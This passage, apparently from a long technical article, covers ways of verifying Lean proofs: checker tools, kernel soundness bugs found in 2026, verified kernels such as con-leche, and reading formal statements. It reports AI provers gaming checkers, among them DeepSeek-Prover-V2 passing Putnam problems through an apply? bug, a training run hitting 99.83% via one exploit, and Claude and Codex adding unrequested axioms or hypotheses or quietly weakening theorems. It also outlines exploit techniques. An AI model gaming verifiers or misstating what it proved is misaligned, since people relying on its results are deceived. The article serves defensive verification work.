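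### Lighter tools and what gets past them

Most Lean users do much less than this, and for honest work they usually don't need more. The editor puts blue double check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. The marks still appear if the theorem relies on an unfinished lemma elsewhere, so people also run `#print axioms`.

This listing is a convenience command that runs inside the same Lean session as the file being checked, so hostile code can change its behaviour. It has also had ordinary bugs. In spring 2025, Lean users found that the command in the newest version reported no axioms for a "theorem" called `f` that stated `False` and had a placeholder for its proof. Lean had displayed an error and the kernel had never accepted `f`, but someone who saw only the command's output could have thought `f` was proved.

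lean4checker addresses a different weakness. It reads the declarations from the `.olean` files and replays them through the kernel, so it catches theorems that bypassed the kernel the first time. With the option `--fresh` it replays the imported files as well. It assumes that the `.olean` files are well formed, and it has no idea which theorem the user wanted. As Carneiro pointed out in Rute's discussion, an empty file would pass.

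SafeVerify, by a developer who goes by GasStationManager, adds the missing comparison. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify* page, it takes two compiled files, a target and a submission, and replays both with the same machinery as lean4checker. For each declaration in the target, it looks for a match in the submission with the same name, kind and type. It also compares the bodies of definitions and checks for extra axioms. Given the file with the redefined square root, it reported that the submission proved `2 = id 2`, where `id` is the function that returns its input. But SafeVerify doesn't replay imported files, and the user has to sandbox the build.

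| Problem in the submission | Axiom listing | lean4checker | SafeVerify | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder or extra axiom | catches | misses | catches | catches |
| Theorem that bypassed the kernel | misses | catches | catches in the main file | catches |
| Theorem missing from the file | catches | misses | catches | catches |
| Changed statement or definition | misses | misses | catches | catches |
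| Hostile code during the build | misses | misses | misses | catches if the sandbox holds |

### Placeholders, added axioms and native evaluation

The word `sorry` lets an author leave a gap in a proof. Lean fills the gap with `sorryAx`, an axiom that proves any statement, and prints a warning. Several other commands insert the same axiom less visibly, so searching a file for "sorry" can miss gaps. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) audited the proofs that developers of recent AI provers had released, and found that the files Goedel-Prover-V2's developers published as solutions to miniF2F were just the benchmark's statements with `sorry` in place of proofs.

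An added axiom may be legitimate. Rute mentions CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, some of which use axioms in their statements. But language models also add axioms that nobody asked for. Patel (2025), in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, described an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally added axioms despite an instruction not to.

Native evaluation is harder to judge. Suppose a proof needs the fact that the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92 is 2. The kernel can compute this by unfolding definitions, but this method is slow for large calculations. The tactic `native_decide` instead has Lean compile the calculation to machine code and run it, then adds an axiom asserting the result. The kernel accepts this axiom without checking the calculation, so the trusted base now includes the Lean compiler.

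It also includes many hand-written shortcuts. Many Lean functions have two versions, a logical definition that the kernel uses and faster code that actually runs. An annotation in the library makes the compiler replace the definition with the faster code, and nothing guarantees that the two agree. Niels Voss, another participant in Rute's discussion, wrote in 2025 that Lean contained hundreds of these shortcuts and that they were very unlikely to all be correct.

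In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published an example in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*. While testing an AI code-review tool, its researchers found a mismatch in a low-level function that extracts part of a string. For a position far beyond the end of the string, the function's logical definition returned the empty string, but its compiled code returned the whole original string. One could therefore prove by ordinary evaluation that the extracted part was empty, and by native evaluation that it wasn't. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so a very short file "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem, with blue check marks beside it.

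The fault affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part within about three hours of the report and removed the remaining mismatch five days later. The kernel had worked correctly. `#print axioms` listed an axiom with `native_decide` in its name in addition to the three standard ones, so anyone who followed the manual would have noticed it.

Until version 4.28, all uses of native evaluation appeared in the listing as one axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since 4.29, Lean has added a separate axiom for each calculation, so a reader can see which results came from compiled code. External checkers still can't confirm those results, because they don't have Lean's compiler.

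A fair number of machine-written proofs use native evaluation. Patel tested coding agents on several benchmarks and got 371 solutions that compiled without placeholders, of which SafeVerify accepted 332. Most of the rejected ones used `native_decide`. Some uses were as harmless as the greatest common divisor example above. In another, for a Putnam problem that required counting certain pairs of subsets of {1, ..., 10}, the agent's entire proof was an instruction to check all of the more than one million pairs. ProofGate found that 11 of the 197 miniF2F proofs released for the prover Kimina used native evaluation, while the other 186 used only the standard axioms. Most of these theorems are probably true, but a single mismatch anywhere in the compiled code can make any statement provable. It therefore makes sense to reject native evaluation by default and consider exceptions individually.

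### Targets with blanks in them

Some problems ask for an object as well as a proof. "Find a number greater than 37" becomes a target with two gaps, a definition and a theorem about it:

```
def large : Nat := sorry
theorem large_lt : 37 < large := sorry
```

In Comparator's terminology, the first gap is a definition hole. Comparator can't require the submitted definition to equal the target's, so it checks only that the name and type match, that the kernel accepts the definition, and that it uses no forbidden axioms. The answer 38 correctly passes these checks.

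An answer can satisfy the theorem without being informative. Comparator's documentation gives the example of a target meant to settle whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The submitter must define a proposition `ChallengeSolution` and prove that it is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The target's author expects `True` or `False`, but a submitter can define `ChallengeSolution` as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial.

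Asking for a Boolean instead of a proposition wouldn't help, because with `Classical.choice` one can define a Boolean as "true if the Riemann hypothesis holds, otherwise false" without knowing which it is. For a yes-or-no question, it's safer to write two targets without holes, one for the statement and one for its negation, and accept a proof of either. If the answer is a number, a submitter can define it as "the number of pairs with the required property", so someone has to check that the submitted answer is a numeral. Comparator's documentation requires an additional check of this kind for every definition hole.

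If a finished definition g in the target uses an unfinished definition f, SafeVerify counts g as unfinished too and allows the submitter to rewrite it. Anyone who writes a target needs to know this, or a submission could change the problem without their noticing.

### Projects with many files

SafeVerify does not check imported files. Carneiro noticed that a submitter could therefore put anything in a second file and import it. This is a serious gap for large AI-written proofs, which are spread over many files.

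In September 2025 an AI system called Gauss produced a Lean proof of a strong form of the prime number theorem. *Checking large AI generated projects* (Rute, 2025) considers how to check such a proof. The theorem's statement used only one definition from outside Mathlib, so there was very little to compare, regardless of the proof's length. Rute suggested extracting the main theorem and the definitions it needs into a small template project, with the proofs left blank, and having a person read the template. lean4checker would then recheck the whole project, and SafeVerify would compare each template file with its finished version.

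Checking a project file by file is logically safe. lean4checker establishes that a file is correct if its imports are, so the whole project is correct if every file passes, down to a library that someone has already checked. The files can be checked in parallel. In practice, though, an imported file may contain dangerous code that runs as soon as Lean loads it, before the check of the next file begins. Comparator avoids this by exporting the whole project, including its imports, and replaying it from the exported data.

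### Good proofs that fail the comparison

Comparing statements symbol by symbol sometimes rejects a correct proof. For example, Lean may find `+` for a type by two different routes and produce two terms that compute to the same thing but aren't identical. Eric Wieser, a Mathlib developer, pointed out in Patel's discussion that even the same text can give different terms in different files. While elaborating a statement, Lean may store parts of it as auxiliary declarations and reuse them later. If an earlier lemma in the submission created such a declaration under another name, the final statement refers to that name, and the comparison fails.

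A mismatch is therefore a reason to look at the two terms, not proof of cheating. Carneiro suggested a way to avoid many of these false alarms. The target's author gives the whole statement a name in a file that both sides import:

```
def Target : Prop := ∀ n : Nat, 0 + n = n
```

The submitter then proves `theorem main : Target`. The proved statement is a single symbol, which leaves little room for accidental differences. If the submitter has proved a variant that computes to the same thing, the kernel can confirm that the proof also has type `Target`. Rute objected that AI provers normally work on statements written out in full, and Carneiro conceded that the method handles some definitions awkwardly, particularly those that range over universes. For a single important theorem, though, these drawbacks seem minor.

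### The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 episode

Much of this practice developed after an incident in 2025. At the end of April, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a prover in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) reported that the large model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of formalized Putnam competition problems, and that the small model solved 13 that the large one had not. The paper presented this as "skill discovery" and noted that the small model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that turns the size of a set into a natural number.

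On 1 May, Wang Jingting, a reader who had been trying out the small model, noticed that the two Putnam proofs in the paper's appendix both used a command called `apply?` and otherwise seemed to prove nothing of substance. Wang raised this in a discussion thread (Jiang, 2025, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*), and others soon confirmed that the proofs were incomplete. `apply?` assists people writing proofs by searching the library for lemmas that might help. If none completes the proof, it fills the gap with the same axiom as `sorry`.

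Lean should have printed a warning, and Zhu (2025) explains why it didn't in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*. In Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, `apply?` inserted a placeholder meant for places where Lean has already reported an error. Lean suppresses later errors that involve this placeholder to spare users repeated messages, but `apply?` hadn't reported an error. `Cardinal.toNat` then caused an unrelated error about universes, which stopped Lean from recording the theorem, and Lean suppressed that message too. The file compiled without errors or warnings, but the theorem wasn't in it.

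DeepSeek's checking apparently relied on those messages. A researcher who had worked on the previous version said that its checker relied on them, and that he expected the new one to work the same way. lean4checker would not have caught the problem, because it rechecks whatever a file contains and the theorem was absent. A tool that Rob Lewis wrote to grade students' homework did catch it, because it looked for the required theorem. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, classed the fault as a user-interface bug. Nobody could use the missing theorem to prove anything else.

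The fault had little effect on DeepSeek's main results. Of the 439 miniF2F solutions that DeepSeek had published, one relied on it. GasStationManager adapted SafeVerify to the old version of Lean and found that the others passed. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, ran SafeVerify on the large model's 49 proofs and accepted them all. He still lowered the score to 47 of 657, because two of the benchmark's statements contained mistakes that made them too easy. Comparing the proofs with their target statements could not have revealed these mistakes, because they were in the targets.

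According to GasStationManager, DeepSeek's revised paper acknowledges that the small model's extra solutions include several Putnam problems it passed by using the bug. The revised paper states that the large model's outputs lack this behaviour, but the faulty miniF2F proof may well have come from the large model, since the revision lowers that model's score by one in the corresponding category.

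Zhu came to think that the small model had learned to exploit the fault, mainly because `Cardinal.toNat` appeared unexpectedly and was just what the trick required. Rute wondered why, in that case, the model hadn't used the trick on every problem. Either way, a model in training tries an enormous number of proofs, so it is likely to come across such flaws. In September 2025, Gittis (2025) reported in *Potential tactic bug* that a model he was training had suddenly reached 99.83% on miniF2F, with every proof exploiting the same bug.

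Lean's developers had unknowingly fixed the original fault in version 4.13, before DeepSeek's release, and they fixed a surviving variant that Zhu found in time for 4.20. *LeanTree* (2025), a toolkit for proof search, bans `apply?` by default, and *Prover Agent* (2025) reran a competing model's experiments because of such bugs. Rute wrote his "1 + 0 = 0" post within a week of the discovery, to argue for an official tool that would compare statements and check axioms, as Comparator now does.

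Full replay is too slow to run after every attempt in training, so Rute proposed a quick check during training and full replay for published results. GasStationManager (2025), in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, suggested also planting false statements among the training problems. If the checker accepts a proof of one, the developers know that the checker has a flaw. This method may miss some flaws, because a model might not seriously attempt an obviously false statement, and discarding the models that get caught could favour those that avoid the planted statements.

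GasStationManager also asked language models to judge proofs by reading them. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both spotted the `apply?` line in the faulty miniF2F proof. Both also judged another DeepSeek proof invalid, although Lean and SafeVerify had accepted it.

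## Checking the proof with independent and verified kernels

The soundness theorem for Lean's logic is about rules on paper. Lean's official kernel is a C++ program that is supposed to follow those rules. If its programmers forgot a check that the rules require, the theorem does not cover the proofs that the kernel wrongly accepts as a result.

A kernel can wrongly reject a proof that follows the rules or wrongly accept one that doesn't. Wrongful rejection is mostly a nuisance, since the author sees an error message and can rewrite the proof or try another kernel, and nobody believes anything false as a result. Wrongful acceptance produces no error message, and an attacker can usually turn a single case into a proof of `False`, from which every statement follows. Developers therefore tolerate some wrongful rejection. For example, Lean's test for whether two expressions are interchangeable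 fails on some pairs that the rules treat as interchangeable.

A kernel that rejected every proof would never accept an incorrect one. A record of accepting no incorrect proofs is therefore informative only if the kernel also accepts the correct proofs that people write.

### The faults of 2026

For years people found very few faults in Lean's kernel that could let a false theorem through. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean at the Lean FRO, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that this changed in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding bugs.

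Besides comparing types, a kernel handles inductive types, according to *Type Checking in Lean 4*. These are types like `Nat` that an author defines by listing constructors. The kernel has to check the constructors and generate the recursor. It may also have special code for number and text literals, so that it can add two large numbers directly instead of unfolding the definition of addition. Several of the year's faults were in these parts.

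The first involved a number literal whose representation in memory was malformed. In January, Hanson (2026) posted *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, with a short file that used such a literal to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's axiom listing showed only `propext`. The kernel didn't check for malformed literals, and its fast arithmetic returned true for two contradictory comparisons. lean4checker and SafeVerify also accepted the file, because they read `.olean` files, which can hold the malformed object. In Comparator's exported text, the literal became an ordinary number, and the proof failed.

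SafeVerify's developer published a fix within six hours. Hanson wasn't sure this counted as a kernel bug. Henrik Böving, one of Comparator's developers, argued in the same discussion that the kernel has to assume its input is made of properly constructed objects and cannot check every piece of memory it reads.

Patrick Hulin found the next fault in July with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes for Lean 4.32.1. A declared value must not contain free variables, which are variables that nothing in the value introduces, because they have no definite meaning outside the place they came from. The kernel checked for them in definitions and theorems but not in opaque declarations, whose values it never unfolds. The fix added the missing check.

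#### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no placeholders, and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the independent kernel in Rust, accepted it.

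De Moura (2026) writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that on 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a small proof of `False` and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix an hour later, Breitner reviewed it, and a patched version of Lean followed.

The missing check concerned nested inductive types, in which the type being defined appears inside another type. For example, one can define a tree as a label together with a list of trees. To handle this, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, here "list of trees", by copying the constructors of the list type and filling in its parameters. If none of a type's constructors mentioned a parameter, the copy left out whatever expression the author had supplied for it, and the kernel never checked that expression. An author could supply one that broke the typing rules and use it to derive `False`. The kernel now checks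 these expressions too.

Ordinary Lean text could not trigger this fault, because the elaborator checks the same expressions. Kumar's file sent its declaration directly to the kernel. But the declaration was still present after export, so Comparator alone did not protect against the fault, according to the Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

nanoda did check the expressions that the official kernel skipped. The old version accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug. A term that takes a field out of a record includes the name of the record's type, and nanoda did not verify that name. Jeremy Chen had reported this, and the author of nanoda had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's proof placed an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in exactly the spot where the official kernel didn't look.

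Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner attributes the timing to models strong enough to find such bugs becoming available around then.

#### August

The developers then searched the kernel for more bugs. The Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) list a dozen changes to the kernel, some of them only precautions. Two fixed bugs that could affect people who used Comparator without an external kernel. One was the Collatz bug. The other was that the kernel failed to recognize that certain types might turn out to be propositions.

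Less than two weeks later, *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) fixed several more faults, including one that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models. To save time, the kernel kept a record of expressions it had found interchangeable. If it had matched a with b and b with c, it grouped all three and would later match a with c, though it might have rejected that match without the earlier comparisons. Its result therefore depended on the order in which it had compared expressions. An OpenAI agent used this to get the kernel to accept a recursor whose type disagreed with the way it computed, and derived `False` from it in two different ways. The kernel now records only the pairs it has compared directly.

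Another fault was in how the kernel checked whether an expression was a proposition, a check it needs because Lean restricts the extraction of data from proofs. The kernel simplified the expression's type and examined the result. If the simplification got stuck, the kernel treated the expression as not being a proposition when it should have reported an error, so it skipped the restriction.

Two more faults were in the software that the kernel runs on. Lean counts the references to each object in memory to determine when to free the object. An attacker could make this counter overflow on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. Older versions of GMP, the library that Lean uses for large numbers, gave wrong results in rare cases.

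Lean is not unusual in having such bugs. Tristan Stérin ran an AI-assisted search for contradictions in both Rocq and Lean. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post prompted by the Collatz case, points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. Each of the Lean faults above arose because the kernel, or the software underneath it, failed to do what Lean's rules require, not because the rules themselves were flawed.

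### What a second kernel adds

The usual defence is to run a proof through several kernels by different authors. The Lean FRO has encouraged people to write more kernels and has been revising Lean's logic to make that easier. It also runs the Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that tests them. The arena had 7 checkers in March 2026 and 36 by late November, in languages including Rust, Haskell, COBOL, Fortran and TeX.

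The November version gives each checker 97 invalid proofs to reject, 150 valid ones to accept and 30 corner cases where either answer is acceptable. Some tests are tiny and exercise a single rule. The largest is the whole of Mathlib, a 5.9 GB file that takes the official kernel about 34 minutes of processor time and the fastest checker about one minute. A checker may decline a test that uses a feature it doesn't support, and the arena counts crashes and timeouts as declined. The arena ranks checkers first on wrongly accepted proofs, then on wrongly rejected ones, and then on speed.

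The official kernel gives the correct answer on all 247 tests that have an expected result. The suite consists largely of problems people have already thought of, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Nine of the 36 entries accept at least one invalid proof. Carneiro's checker, Lean4Lean, accepts no invalid proofs but rejects seven valid ones, which is the safer kind of error.

#### One in a million

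Suppose two checkers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a particular fault in a proof. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. If their errors are not independent, the second factor is the chance that the second checker misses the fault *given that the first one has*. If that chance is 1 in 10, because different programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, both checkers miss the fault with probability 1/10,000, which is a hundred times larger. If the second checker contains a translation of the first one's code, the second factor is close to 1 and the second check adds almost nothing.

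The faults of 2026 show something of each case:

| Fault in official Lean | nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked expressions in nested types (Collatz) | rejects the proof if up to date | has the same fault |
| Comparisons that depend on order | rejects the proofs | not reported |
| Stuck types treated as non-propositions | accepts the bogus proof | probably rejects it |
| Overflowing reference counter | unaffected | not reported |

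Lean4Lean shared the Collatz fault because Carneiro had based its handling of inductive types on the official code. On 1 August, de Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the fake Collatz proof had needed two distinct bugs in two programs. Three weeks later, the developers announced the fault with stuck types. A bogus proof that exploited this fault in the official kernel also passed nanoda.

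The arena's results also suggest that different checkers tend to make the same errors. Six entries wrongly accept the same invalid proof, which involves nested inductive types. Two pairs among the six have nearly the same name and presumably share code, so we count only one from each pair. The remaining four checkers are written in Rust, C++, Lean and a new language called Vow, and wrongly accept 2, 3, 5 and 2 of the 97 invalid proofs. If these errors were scattered at random, the chance of all four checkers accepting the same invalid proof would be about 60/97³, or 1 in 15,000. These are among the less mature entries, so we can infer little about whether nanoda and the official kernel share errors. But the overlap does show that writing a checker in a different language is not enough to make its errors independent.

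#### When somebody is searching

The one-in-a-million figure also assumes that the proof is wrong by accident. Someone who wants a false theorem accepted can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a one-in-a-million chance of passing both checkers, the probability that at least one of a million attempts passes is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

An attacker, or a model working for one, would read the source code of both kernels, find a flaw in each, and design a proof that exploits both, as Kumar's proof did, rather than make random attempts. How often a kernel errs on ordinary proofs then hardly matters. What matters is whether it has any usable flaw, and in the summer of 2026 the official kernel had several. A second kernel still helps, because the attacker must find a second flaw and make the two work together, but it doesn't make success a thousand times less likely.

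People disagree about whether AI systems will do this without being asked. Breitner has not yet seen an agent try to exploit Lean bugs without being told to, and considers the worry theoretical so far. In 2025, models in training exploited Lean's front end, which gives some reason for concern, although they used faults in error reporting and tactics and did not defeat a kernel.

In *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, two formal-methods practitioners, Max and Thomas, bet $256. Max bets that within a year somebody will publish an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator but has a flaw that experienced Lean programmers need at least 48 hours to find. The flaw could be a bug or a misleading formal statement. He argues that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and that Lean is an attractive training environment.

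Thomas, who reviews Lean metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative, also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but he bets that people will catch the cheating quickly. A proof that gets past the kernel still has to look normal under every other form of inspection, and hacks tend to be brittle. For example, the declaration in the Collatz file produces an error when someone writes it out as ordinary Lean text, and anyone who reviewed that file could find the cheat. Thomas concedes that a small exploit inside a very large proof would be much harder to spot. That case is more relevant to the proofs of 2026, which run to millions of lines.

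### Kernels with a correctness proof

A more thorough remedy is to prove that a checker never accepts an invalid proof. Testing and careful design are not substitutes for this. The arena's page *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes a kernel written entirely by AI agents as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but the kernel accepts two of the invalid proofs.

#### Lean4Lean

Carneiro wrote Lean4Lean in Lean itself, so that he could state and prove theorems about the program. It was the first complete checker for Lean 4 apart from the official one. It can check all of Mathlib, and in his original tests it ran 20 to 50% slower than the official kernel.

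Carneiro is working towards a theorem that if the program accepts a declaration, then Lean's rules, as he has formalized them, allow it. Together with a proof that the rules are sound, this would show that the program never wrongly accepts a declaration. He has proved the theorem for parts of the kernel, and the work exposed one soundness bug, which has since been fixed. The proof does not yet cover inductive types. De Moura thinks that anyone who had tried to complete it for them would have found the Collatz bug, because that part of the proof would have been impossible. The remaining parts also need some form of the conjecture that each term has essentially one type.

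#### con-leche

In October 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced con-leche, a kernel whose proof is finished. Breitner had started the project that summer, and Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the program and the proof under his close supervision.

The theorem is that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is the complete list of declarations that a proof relies on, including the theorem being proved. The model assigns a set to each declaration, along the lines of Carneiro's model of Lean. An environment that contains a proof of `False` has no such model, so con-leche cannot accept it. Con-leche also cannot accept arbitrary added axioms, because one of them could assert `False`.

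The proof assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. An assumption like this is unavoidable because Lean cannot prove its own consistency. Under this assumption, the theorem rules out the kind of programming mistake behind the Collatz case. It also supplies much of what was missing in January, when the soundness of Carneiro's model had been proved only on paper.

The theorem connects the program directly to the model, whereas Carneiro's plan goes through the typing rules. Breitner and Claude may have finished first partly because the model does not require the conjecture about unique types.

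The guarantee covers only wrongly accepting a proof, so the evidence that con-leche is useful comes from running it. It accepts Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel. In the arena it gives no wrong answers, though it declines nine of the tests that have an expected result.

#### con-ron, and what remains underneath

con-leche's proof is about the program as its source code defines it. Before anyone can run the program, Lean's compiler has to translate it into machine code, and that code then relies on Lean's runtime for memory management and on a library for large numbers. The overflowing counter and the GMP errors of August were faults at this level, and the theorem would not have excluded either of them. The same goes for the mismatch between definition and compiled code that Trail of Bits found in September, if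 a checker happened to use the affected function.

In response, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and called the result con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron refines con-leche's algorithm. Refinement means, roughly, that con-ron does only what the original algorithm allows, so con-leche's guarantee carries over. One must also trust that Aeneas represents the Rust code correctly.

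con-ron depends on Rust's compiler and runtime instead of Lean's. De Moura argues that the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both, so that a proof that passes both kernels is well protected against errors of this kind. This is an independence argument again, but a better one than before. The two kernels share an algorithm, which would normally make joint failure likely, but the algorithm is the part that has a proof. What remains is a pair of compilers and runtimes that different people developed for different purposes. An attacker would need compatible flaws in both, and would have to trigger them with nothing but the data in an exported proof.

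None of these proofs covers the hardware, the program that exports a proof from Lean, or the program that compares its statement with the target. A memory error can make a checker accept a proof it should reject, and attacks such as Rowhammer can flip bits deliberately by repeatedly reading nearby memory. Running the check again on a different machine guards against accidental errors and makes attacks harder.

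Since version 4.35.0, users no longer need to assemble these checks themselves. The command `lake check` exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel inside a sandbox. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs nanoda, Lean4Lean, con-leche and con-ron, as well as a build of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption. There is little reason not to use this option for an important theorem from an untrusted source. The Collatz case shows that users should also update the kernels first.

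#### Candle and MetaRocq

Other proof assistants had verified checkers earlier. HOL Light is a proof assistant for higher-order logic with one of the smallest kernels. Candle is a version of HOL Light written in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. Candle's developers used the proof assistant HOL4 to prove that any theorem the running program produces is true in the standard set-theoretic interpretation of higher-order logic, provided a large enough universe of sets exists.

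Candle's theorem applies to the machine code because the compiler is also proved correct. A compiler bug of the kind that con-ron guards against would contradict a proved theorem. Users must still trust the hardware, the operating system, and the accuracy of the mathematical description of the processor. Kumar co-wrote Candle, and according to the LessWrong wager he published the Collatz "disproof" as part of the launch of his company, which uses Candle. That is a reason to discount some of the drama around the case, but not the bug itself.

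MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, formalizes Rocq's core rules in Rocq and includes a checker for them. The checker is proved to accept a term exactly when the formalized rules allow it, which rules out both wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a term. The proof assumes that every computation with well-typed terms terminates. Rocq cannot prove this assumption about itself, because it would imply Rocq's consistency. MetaRocq does not cover every feature of Rocq's own kernel, and people normally run the checker as compiled OCaml code, so they must still trust the OCaml compiler.

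For someone starting from scratch, Candle offers the most complete guarantee, from the logic down to the machine code. But recent large AI-written proofs are in Lean and depend on Mathlib. Moving one to HOL Light would require translating the statement and everything it relies on into a different logic, and then checking the translation.

### Is this circular?

The official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. Anyone who uses con-leche because they doubt the official kernel therefore still seems to be relying on that kernel.

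But they are relying on it for much less. With con-leche, the official kernel only has to have been right about one existing proof, which an attacker cannot change by writing a malicious file later. It would otherwise have to be right about every proof that anyone submits, including proofs designed to exploit it. An ordinary proof is also unlikely to trigger a kernel bug by accident. The Collatz bug, for instance, required a declaration that the elaborator would never have let through.

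Anyone who doubts that con-leche's proof is an ordinary one, because Claude wrote it, can check it with other kernels. The arena's tests include a 669 MB export called "con-leche", which appears to be the project together with its proof. In November, 27 of the 36 entries accepted it, including nanoda and Lean4Lean, which do not share the official kernel's C++ code. con-leche accepted it too, but that adds no evidence, since a faulty checker might well accept a bogus proof of its own correctness.

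These checks do not give certainty, because they all use some version of Lean's logic, and an inconsistent logic would also prove con-leche sound. No kernel can discharge the assumption about set theory, so people have to judge it.

Someone also has to read con-leche's theorem, including its definitions of "accepts", "environment" and "model". If the definition of a model were so loose that every environment had one, all 27 kernels would still correctly accept the proof. The theorem would be true but would give no reason to trust con-leche.

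## Reading the formal statement: does it say what was meant?

Anyone who writes a target for Comparator, or reads con-leche's theorem, has to judge whether a formal statement has the intended meaning. Readers can use the definition of success in *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), which requires the formal theorem to state exactly the informal one, under the same definitions, without adding assumptions or dropping conditions. Lean does not check this, but a person usually can without understanding the proof, because even a proof of several million lines may have a statement only a few lines long.

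### Five steps, applied to one theorem

The extreme value theorem is a good example to practise on. If a real-valued function is continuous on a nonempty compact set of real numbers, then it has a maximum on that set. For sets of real numbers, "compact" means closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints. In Lean, leaving out the proof:

```
theorem evt (s : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
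    (hs : IsCompact s) (hne : s.Nonempty) (hf : ContinuousOn f s) :
    ∃ x ∈ s, ∀ y ∈ s, f y ≤ f x
```

1. Name each object and its structure. Here `s` is a set of real numbers and `f` is a function from reals to reals, as in the English. This step can fail in undramatic ways. Tekriwal, Teranishi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing*, gave Claude Code a convergence theorem about real matrices. Claude stated it first for continuous linear maps and then, after a complaint, for complex matrices, because Mathlib defines one of the notions involved over the complex numbers. The version they wanted takes a real matrix and treats it as complex only in the one condition that needs this.

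2. Match every hypothesis. "Compact" corresponds to `hs`, "nonempty" to `hne` and "continuous" to `hf`. It helps to tick the words off on paper.

3. Check the order of the quantifiers. The statement has "there exists x" before "for all y", so a single x has to work for every y.

4. Match the whole conclusion. Many textbooks state the theorem for a maximum and a minimum, and `evt` covers only half of that version. When OpenAI's agent Codex could not prove Taylor's theorem for functions of several variables, it replaced the theorem with the one-variable case, as Tekriwal and colleagues noticed.

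5. Look for anything that the informal claim does not contain. Without explicit instructions, Claude took inequalities that it should have proved and added them to the theorem as hypotheses. The team's standing instructions came to include the line "A faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem."

A theorem can depend on assumptions that don't appear in its own text. A line that begins with `variable`, perhaps hundreds of lines earlier in the file, can add hypotheses to the theorems after it. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) mentions inconsistent variables of this kind as one of the simplest ways for a proof to look believable when it isn't. The command `#check` displays the theorem with these variables included. Definitions can also contain assumptions. If a theorem begins "let S be a `Solver`", the definition of `Solver` may already include the error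 bound that the theorem is supposed to establish.

#### How far down to read

`IsCompact`, `ContinuousOn` and `Set.Nonempty` are defined elsewhere, so their definitions need to be checked too, along with the definitions those use. Their names are not enough to go on, because anyone can write down a complicated statement and call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns. The page also warns beginners that defining and naming the statement 2 + 2 = 5 does not prove it.

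A reader can reasonably stop checking definitions at library terms already in wide use. If Mathlib's definition of continuity were wrong, some of the many people who rely on it would have failed to prove a fact they knew to be true. Such use can be better evidence of what a term means than the definition itself. Mathlib defines `IsCompact` through filters, an abstract way of handling limits, and few readers could recognize "closed and bounded" in that definition. But Mathlib also contains a proof that a set of real numbers satisfies `IsCompact` exactly when it is closed and bounded, which is easier to understand.

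Definitions written for a particular statement have no such history and deserve most of the attention. How many there are depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences, rates the risk of misstatement in its field as relatively low because the statements mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture is at the other extreme. It equates two quantities attached to an elliptic curve, and the number theorist Kevin Buzzard pointed out in reply to Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, that Mathlib defined neither. Anyone who claimed a Lean proof at that time would have had to supply both definitions, and a reader would have had to check them.

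### The same theorem with two small mistakes

Suppose the author forgets `hne`:

```
theorem evt_without_nonempty (s : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (hs : IsCompact s) (hf : ContinuousOn f s) :
    ∃ x ∈ s, ∀ y ∈ s, f y ≤ f x
```

This is false because the empty set is compact and every function is continuous on it, but it contains no x. Mathematicians often leave "nonempty" unsaid, so a faithful translation of a carelessly worded sentence can be false.

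Now suppose that the author keeps all the hypotheses but swaps the quantifiers:

```
theorem evt_reversed (s : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
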